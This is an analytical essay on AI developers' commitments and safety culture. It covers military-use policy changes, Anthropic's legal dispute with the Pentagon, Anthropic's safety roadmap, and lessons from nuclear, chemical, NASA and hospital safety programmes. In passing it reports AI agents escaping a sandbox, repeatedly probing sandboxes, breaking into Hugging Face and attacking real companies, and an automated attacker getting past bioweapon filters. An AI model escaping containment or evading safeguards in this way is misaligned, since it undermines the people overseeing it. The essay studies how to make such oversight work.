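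OpenAI's rules for customers banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words without an announcement. It kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons. By December it had agreed to supply AI for shooting down drones, and in June 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI's stated reason is that potential adversaries are adopting AI too. In November 2024, Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its own ban on military uses.

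The companies' argument about adversaries is serious, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still want democracies to have good defences. But the companies could have made the same argument when they wrote their bans. By 2024 the Pentagon was offering AI developers much larger contracts, so keeping the bans meant giving up more money. Google and OpenAI would both have nearly clean records here if a study counted only proven breaches, because each rewrote its rule instead of openly breaking it.

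### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude after the Pentagon threatened to punish it for them. Its rules for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

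On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger while the second implied it was essential.

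He gives different reasons for his two limits. He considers mass surveillance of citizens incompatible with democracy even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons because he considers current models too unreliable. He accepts that such weapons may one day be vital, so Anthropic could drop this limit when models improve without contradicting itself.

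On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which no American company had received before. The next day OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term that its system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans.

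Anthropic sued the Department of War on 9 March. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The potential losses depended partly on how broadly the ban applied. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the ban covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and so did not affect most customers.

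The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to defend a country within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would ever have a veto over the department. An army also needs to know that its tools will work during an operation. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help it move to another supplier. That answers much of the Pentagon's argument, because a government that dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, and its dislike does not justify punishing the seller.

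Two courts have disagreed about the punishment, under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block uses it disliked (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge replied that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply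 chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, given how it has treated similar rulings (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic kept its word even though doing so hurt the company, which is stronger evidence of commitment than a policy document. But nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether it respected the limits while it used Claude. The limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did.

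This became a pressing problem after an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children on 28 February. Press reports suggested that a targeting system containing Claude may have played a part. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's lines because a human made the final decision. His reading fits the wording of those limits, which allow such a use as long as a human makes the final decision. Some of the index's reviewers praised Anthropic's limits on surveillance, but the panel criticised the company's "questionable military engagements".

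### Anthropic's safety roadmap

Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, with dates, and logs each change. This makes its record unusually easy to check, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has met each goal.

| Goal | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious research projects on security | Met by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep user data | Met on 29 March |
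| Set a further goal on user data, or announce that there would be none | Announced on 5 May that there would be none |
| Finish the first phase of the security projects | Postponed from 15 May to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | Met in July |
| Build an internal red team that finds more than outside testers do | Met more than two months early |
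| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave | Partly met, then retired |

The red-team result is the best documented. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people who had competed for rewards to get past its biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three versions of the filters, the automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and tied it in the other. It took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

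Anthropic gave a reason each time it backed away from a commitment. It postponed the security projects because it thought the same staff could reduce risk more by fixing many ordinary weaknesses first. When it declared the projects broadly complete, it admitted that it had built prototypes of isolated computer systems without matching physical security. It dropped the follow-up goal on user data because it already had a major project on the subject and thought another deadline would not help.

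Anthropic retired its goal of checking samples of its training data and rewards against the constitution. It stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to end a duplicate check, if the check could find problems. In April 2026 Anthropic had found faults in more than a tenth of its training environments, so it would help to know whether the abandoned check had examined any of them. Anthropic also conceded that it had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.

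Anthropic has said it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it "can't execute". Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a company that is failing to meet a goal can usually point to more urgent work. The dates provide limited evidence. Anthropic announced the postponement ten days before the old deadline, which is better than explaining it afterwards, but it reported on the new deadline 19 days late. Outsiders could judge more easily if someone independent of the company decided whether each goal had been met.

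### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public's trust in chemical companies collapsed. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions each American factory reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was, with those of other factories of its size and type.

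Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found signs that they improved more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties and at that time required no outside inspection, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Studies of AI promises lack this kind of comparison because almost every leading AI developer signs the same commitments, which leaves few similar companies to serve as non-members.

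Later research is more mixed. In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership increased toxic air pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

The nuclear industry's programme has a much better reputation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. Chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. In 1988, after the closure, the institute condemned the company's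 management in a letter to its directors, and the top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But every operator joined the institute and the government tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the institute caused. Inspections also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

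| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for breaking the industry's own rules | No explicit penalty | Poor grades, higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives | None for voluntary promises; some legal fines for breaking a published framework |
| Inspection | None required from outside | Regular, at every plant | By invitation, on terms the company negotiates |
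| Cost of a rival's accident | Shared damage to reputation | Shared bills and the threat of closure | Some shared damage, but customers may switch to a rival |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Yes, for pollution and workplace safety | Yes, with power to close plants | Partial, and still developing |

Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard history of the nuclear institute, called the operators "hostages of each other". Another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor. American law also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident causes more damage than its operator's insurance covers. Most of these companies supplied electricity in separate regions, so they could discuss their mistakes without losing customers to one another.

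AI developers are also vulnerable to each other's failures, but to a lesser degree. OpenAI's break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, and the inquiries that followed may produce rules for all developers. But a developer can gain from a rival's trouble, as when OpenAI's customers threatened to move to Anthropic after a delayed release. Developers compete directly for customers and staff, so each has a reason to keep useful safety lessons to itself.

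The US government has some power to stop a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Export controls used this way are a blunt emergency measure. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, enforce detailed rules every day and can act when a company ignores the industry's own inspectors.

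Legislators could copy the nuclear industry's shared liability for accidents more easily than the rest of its system. If every frontier developer had to help pay for a serious accident at any of them, each would want to know how the others ran their tests. But the arrangement would need public reporting, because companies that would all be hurt by a scandal have a reason to hide it. The nuclear industry's institute, for example, does not publish its plant grades.

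## Whether a culture of humility can be made to work

Inspectors and fines influence only some of what happens inside a company. Staff at a frontier developer decide every day whether a strange log entry is worth reporting or a test result is good enough, usually with no outsider watching. Many of these decisions depend on cultural humility, an organisation's habit of treating its own judgement as fallible. Staff have to act on this habit by inviting challenge, stopping when unsure and correcting themselves in public.

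### What counts as humility

Doctors and nurses use the same phrase for a way of treating people from other backgrounds, whereas a developer's humility concerns how it judges danger. *Addressing culture within healthcare settings* traces the medical idea to 1998 and lists its three parts as critical self-reflection, challenging imbalances of power, and institutional accountability. A clinician with this kind of humility learns from patients about their lives instead of claiming to be an expert on their culture. Both kinds of humility are easier to teach to individuals than to build into an institution. In medicine, according to *Becoming the student of the patient*, training concentrates on personal attitudes and gives little attention to the institutional part.

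Safety culture is a broader term for all the shared habits and beliefs that affect safety in an organisation. Safety researchers rank these cultures on a scale from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame each other, to "generative", where they look for hidden faults before anything goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether AI companies look for faults in this way, as well as whether they have written policies. A company can have strict procedures and well-trained staff and still lack humility if nobody is allowed to ask whether the procedures suit a new kind of model.

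Sounding humble is easy, since an executive can say "we could be wrong" in every interview and never change a plan. Humility also differs from indecision. A nurse who halts a procedure because the doctor has skipped a step acts quickly and firmly. A humble company decides in advance what would change its mind, while an indecisive one keeps ordering tests without saying what result would settle the matter.

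Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to measure control by the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. That number is also a good sign of humility. An outsider with access to a company's records could count several other signs, though a company could fake any of them.

| Sign | What to count | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges change decisions | Share of written objections that led to a different plan | Log trivial objections and accept them |
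| Bad news travels | Days from the first sighting of a problem until a senior manager hears of it | Record the first sighting late |
| Doubt leads to a halt | Times staff stopped work because a result was unclear | Stop only cheap work |
| Staff check their own confidence | Share of predictions made with 90% confidence that come true | Predict only easy things |
| The company corrects itself | Errors it published before an outsider found them | Publish only small errors |

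If a safety team makes 50 predictions about how new models will behave, each with 90% confidence, about 45 should come true. If only 35 do, the team is overconfident, and its next assurance that a model is safe deserves less trust. Few other signs of humility are as easy to measure, and a company could start keeping such a record immediately.

### The argument for relying on culture

The case for culture rests on four premises: rules cover only the situations somebody foresaw, people have to use their judgement in the rest, culture shapes that judgement, and leaders can shape culture. If all four are true, a company that neglects its culture leaves to chance how its staff will handle dangers nobody foresaw.

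The premise about rules is the least likely to be wrong. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply research on industrial disasters to AI and note that designers often imagine fewer behaviours than the real system can produce. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested sandbox. A company can write a more general rule, such as "halt any run in which the model does something the team cannot explain". But engineers see many small oddities that turn out to be harmless, so somebody still has to decide which ones should halt a run.

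A company can rely less on that person's judgement. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this by making a halt the default when staff are in doubt. An outside supervisor could also make some of the decisions. Neither arrangement helps if the engineer who first notices a problem dismisses it, and whether that happens depends more on the engineer's surroundings than on any rule.

### Two space shuttles

NASA's two shuttle disasters are the best-known evidence that culture affects judgement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was a rubber seal in a booster rocket that had failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that the seals were dangerous.

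The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA came to accept the seal problem that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and recorded it through the proper procedure. The shuttles came home safely, and people came to expect the damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her account is more worrying than a story of reckless managers breaking rules, because most of the people involved believed they were following the rules and being careful.

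The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers attacked their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the launch poll, in which every station must say "go" and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, as a model for AI developers, but such a poll works only if the people who answer it have heard the objections.

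NASA reorganised its safety work after Challenger. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up while returning to Earth, killing seven more people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

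The official inquiry concluded that NASA's culture and organisation had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. It also found that NASA's safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. Among its main remedies, it recommended an independent technical authority, because it doubted that NASA could maintain a better attitude without one.

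The two space shuttle disasters support the premise that culture shapes judgement, but in both cases the culture made judgement worse. Staff at AI developers may similarly start to treat sandbox probing as normal after a model has tried it a hundred times without getting out. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Two disasters at one agency, studied in hindsight, cannot show how much culture usually matters. Investigators who know the outcome can find warning signs that seemed unremarkable at the time. Many organisations with equally poor habits have probably never had a famous accident, so nobody has studied them.

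### What surveys of workers show

Researchers can compare workplaces by measuring safety climate, the extent to which employees think their organisation really values safety. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that workplaces with a better climate have fewer accidents. The correlations mostly fall between about −0.1 and −0.4, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. A work group's shared view of safety tends to correlate more strongly with accidents than one person's view does. A correlation of −0.3 means that differences in climate account for about 9% of the variation in accidents, which is useful, but most of the variation has other causes.

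Some of that relationship probably runs the other way. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Someone who has just seen a colleague hurt may well give the employer a low score. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) compared survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites with records of fires, leaks and similar incidents. Employees' views of everyday housekeeping were related to environmental incidents in both the year before and the year after the survey.

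The leaks and fires are more relevant to AI than the injuries are. A company can have very few minor injuries and still be close to an explosion, because preventing injuries and preventing explosions take different precautions. A frontier developer's worst accident would probably have little in common with its everyday ones, so a good record on small incidents is only weak evidence that the risk of a disaster is low.

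Researchers know less about what produces a good climate. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed?*, note that its causes "are not well established", although managers frequently ask how to improve it. The premise that leaders can shape culture is therefore the weakest of the four. Leaders clearly have some influence, but an executive who wants a humbler company has no proven method to follow.

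### Nurses who could stop a doctor

Hospitals have come closest to testing such a method. In 2003 a safety programme began in intensive care units in Michigan, partly to reduce infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes how staff learned five precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular antiseptic. A nurse was to watch each insertion with a checklist and, except in an emergency, stop any doctor who skipped a step. The units also took part in a wider effort to improve their safety culture.

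In the 103 units studied, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Nearly half of the units supplied no figures from before the programme, but the improvement was larger among the 53 that reported throughout. The study had no control group and did not measure how much each part of the programme contributed.

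Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, worked with the programme's leaders to reconstruct why it succeeded. They think hospitals influenced one another through regular meetings and shared results. Nurses could object more safely because the evidence for the five precautions was strong. If a doctor insisted on carrying on, a nurse could phone the programme's leaders. No nurse ever did, but some got their way by threatening to. When a unit failed to send its infection figures, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and a unit that still sent nothing risked losing its place in the programme.

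On this account, persuasion worked partly because there was some force behind it. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues built their explanation afterwards and describe it as hypotheses for others to test.

England copied the programme from 2009 to 2011, under the name Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days in the first group to 1.48 overall, close to Michigan's final figure. But each group of hospitals that joined later started at about the rate the previous group had reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care fell just as quickly, although the programme did not target them. Much of the improvement was therefore probably part of a trend already under way. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* also reports that hospitals varied a lot in how they detected and reported infections.

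Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours watching staff in the units and interviewed 98 of them for *Explaining Matching Michigan*. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one changed radically because of the programme, five strengthened what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Only two consistently used the checklist during insertions, as intended. Every unit was supposed to form a safety team, but one team met only by email. A junior doctor described inserting lines with just a pair of gloves because a senior doctor did it that way and would make life miserable for anyone who objected.

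The attitude of senior doctors made the biggest difference. In the unit that changed radically, staff learned from new figures that their infection rate was much higher than anyone had realised. A young consultant then persuaded colleagues to follow the same rules as their juniors, and nurses watched the consultants' insertions too. Elsewhere, staff often saw the programme as one more government order about a problem they had already solved. Some had good reason to, because English units had been working to reduce these infections for years and began with about half of Michigan's average rate.

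A randomised trial gives the programme better support. It covered 45 intensive care units in two American hospital systems, and half of the hospitals started seven months before the others. By the end of 2007, infections in the early group had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 line days, while infections in the later group had fallen from 2.71 to 2.16. The later group's rate then fell too, to below 1. The package seems to work, at least where hospitals have plenty of room to improve. But it combined medical precautions with the cultural programme, so the trial cannot show what the culture added. In England, some units reached low infection rates while largely ignoring the cultural part.

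A frontier developer could copy the nurse's role for steps that are equally easy to check. For example, before a hacking test starts, someone from another team could watch an engineer try to reach the internet from the test environment, and block the test if the attempt succeeds. That check would probably have revealed the open connection behind Claude's attacks on real companies. A checklist for deciding whether a model's values are sound would be much harder to write, because researchers have no equivalent of the five precautions.

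### Can careful people run a dangerous system?

Even an excellent culture might not be enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody anticipates. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. For this reason, Perrow thought the world should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

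Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took a more hopeful view after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations because they seemed to have far fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest. Staff worried constantly about failure, distrusted simple explanations and let whoever knew most take charge in a crisis, whatever their rank. In one often-told story, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they praised the sailor in front of the crew.

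Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of America's nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. One of them was caused by an alarm system meant to make bases safer. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, which was probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that commanders often learned little from such events, because honest reports would have embarrassed them.

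The two sides can agree that good habits probably make accidents rarer without making them impossible, but they still disagree about whether "rare" is good enough. A safe record is weaker evidence than it seems, because an organisation with a 2% chance of disaster each year has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. No frontier developer has worked with highly capable agents for anywhere near that long.

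AI development is complex in Perrow's sense. How tightly coupled it is depends on the accident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been misbehaving for weeks, so people with better habits would have had time to intervene. A future system that copied itself to outside computers within minutes would not give them that time. The high-reliability organisations also have advantages that AI developers lack. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operations with familiar aircraft, and its commanders can cancel a flight without losing customers. AI developers change their most important technology every few months and face rivals who may keep going if they pause.

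Some writers hope to transfer the habits anyway. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes them specific requirements for researchers, including documentation, adversarial testing and several layers of safety checks. Although this turns much of the culture into rules, it is a sensible way to start, because a manager can check whether a team has run an adversarial test but not whether it is worried enough about failure.

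### Why a developer may not stay humble

Competition can reward confidence even if most developers are cautious. Suppose five developers each assess the same dangerous experiment, and each has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk and going ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The most confident company determines what happens, and it may then attract the investment and staff that the others lose. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Their work suggests that a company can guard against it alone by treating the refusal of several able rivals to do something as evidence that it has missed something itself. This works only if companies know what their rivals have declined to do and why, and companies seldom publish that information.

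Hiring can have a similar effect. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build rarely apply to build it, and some who come to think so leave, as one researcher did publicly in September 2026. Those who remain are more likely to believe in the project. A company can offset this by inviting outside critics and by promoting people whose warnings turned out to be right. Kroll and colleagues recommend incentives for "curmudgeons", people who criticise everything. A company would need to judge them by the quality of their objections, since someone who objects to every plan doesn't help it tell which plans are bad.

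Money may be a bigger problem than personality. Staff who own shares in their company have the same financial reasons to go ahead as it does. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to cut short safety work on the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new system was safe because a similar one had performed well in a military aircraft, but the airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about. A developer under pressure could make the same mistake by reusing the safety argument for its last model. People with a financial interest can still judge well, as surgeons can when they recommend operations they are paid to perform, but it is unwise to rely on their self-restraint alone. A company could at least pay the people who review its models in a way that doesn't depend on the share price.

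A company can also set up structures just to look humble. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite research on organisations that adopt respectable procedures while their daily work continues unchanged. Some of England's safety teams were examples. But a procedure adopted for show can sometimes become a real habit. *Explaining Michigan* suggests that people may follow a ritual at first because it is convenient and later find it hard to imagine working any other way. Outsiders can tell the difference by checking whether decisions change. If a review meeting has approved every plan for two years, either the plans were exceptionally good or the review is having little effect.

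The hardest objection to answer is that a company's staff may carefully question each test and safeguard but never question whether their company should be the one to build the technology. Humility about details could even strengthen their belief that it should, because they may see how careful they are and conclude that the world is safer with their company in the lead.

A defender can reply that a company can doubt a belief without giving it up. Anthropic, for example, might be correct that if it stopped while others continued, someone worse would take the lead. A humble company would treat that as a claim to test. It could publish what evidence would make it stop, ask people with no stake in the company to argue each year that such evidence now exists, and answer them in public.

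### What outsiders know about AI companies

Direct evidence about culture inside frontier developers is thin. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies they studied 10% or less for risk culture. Anthropic and xAI each got 50%, Anthropic for promising regular training in information security and xAI for saying it might survey employees about important future developments. But a promise of security training is very weak evidence that an engineer can contradict a vice-president. Promises to let staff speak up varied widely, and Anthropic and G42 arguably made the strongest.

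An anonymous survey of safety climate would be more useful, but no leading developer appears to publish one. Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, but it covered how they used Claude at work, not whether they felt able to object to a decision.

Incident reports are hard to interpret as evidence of culture. In a 1996 study of eight hospital teams, Amy Edmondson expected better-run teams to report fewer medication errors. They reported more, apparently because their members felt safe admitting them. A developer that discloses many incidents may have more accidents or may be more honest, and one that discloses none may not be looking for them. It helps to ask who found the problem and whether the company questioned its first explanation.

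By that standard, the record of 2026 is mixed. Anthropic clearly corrected itself in public when it withdrew its reassuring first account of its own break-ins, although an accident at OpenAI had prompted the search for them. Anthropic's April freeze on training environments is a good example of stopping when unsure. But the company expressed more confidence in the public version of its August risk report than in the confidential one.

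OpenAI interpreted its results on Astra cautiously, and it changed some of its tests for gpt-oss after outside reviewers objected. But bad news spread slowly inside the company before the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies also sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Protecting trade secrets justifies some control, but a company that wanted to be challenged would have asked for less.

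These examples show that a frontier developer can make humble decisions, but not how common such decisions are, because outsiders mostly see the ones a company chooses to describe. Outsiders could judge this much better if they knew how many serious internal objections each company received in a year and how many of them changed a decision.

### Culture and rules

Rules go out of date and staff can obey them without thinking, which is an argument for replacing them with culture. The Challenger engineers followed procedure and still accepted a fatal fault. But Columbia is strong evidence against relying on culture alone. NASA knew the lesson of Challenger as well as any organisation could, and the old habits returned because schedules were tight and the safety staff lacked independence. A company's culture can also change when its leaders leave, its workforce doubles or it starts to lose money,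 and nobody outside needs to approve the change.

A culture of humility works better as a support for rules than as a replacement for them. Nurses in Michigan had a checklist, the authority to stop a doctor and someone to call. Many nurses in England had the same checklist but less support from senior doctors, and the list often went unused. An AI developer can likewise give engineers the formal power to halt a training run, but those who expect a hostile reaction will hesitate to use it.

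Culture also comes partly from rules. If staff must report near misses, and managers respond by fixing problems instead of punishing people, reporting may come to feel normal. This is the most practical route for a developer, because managers can change a rule in a week but cannot order people to be humble. The evidence that this works is suggestive at best, because the hospital studies never tested the rules and the culture separately.

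A developer could start with one step that is easy to check, let a junior person from another team stop it, and publish how often that happened. It would then have to subject its leaders to the same kind of check. In the English unit that changed most, consultants had nurses watch them perform insertions so that juniors could see that the rules applied to everyone. Similarly, a frontier developer's chief executive could put each plan for a new model through a written challenge before approving it, and let someone else report what changed.
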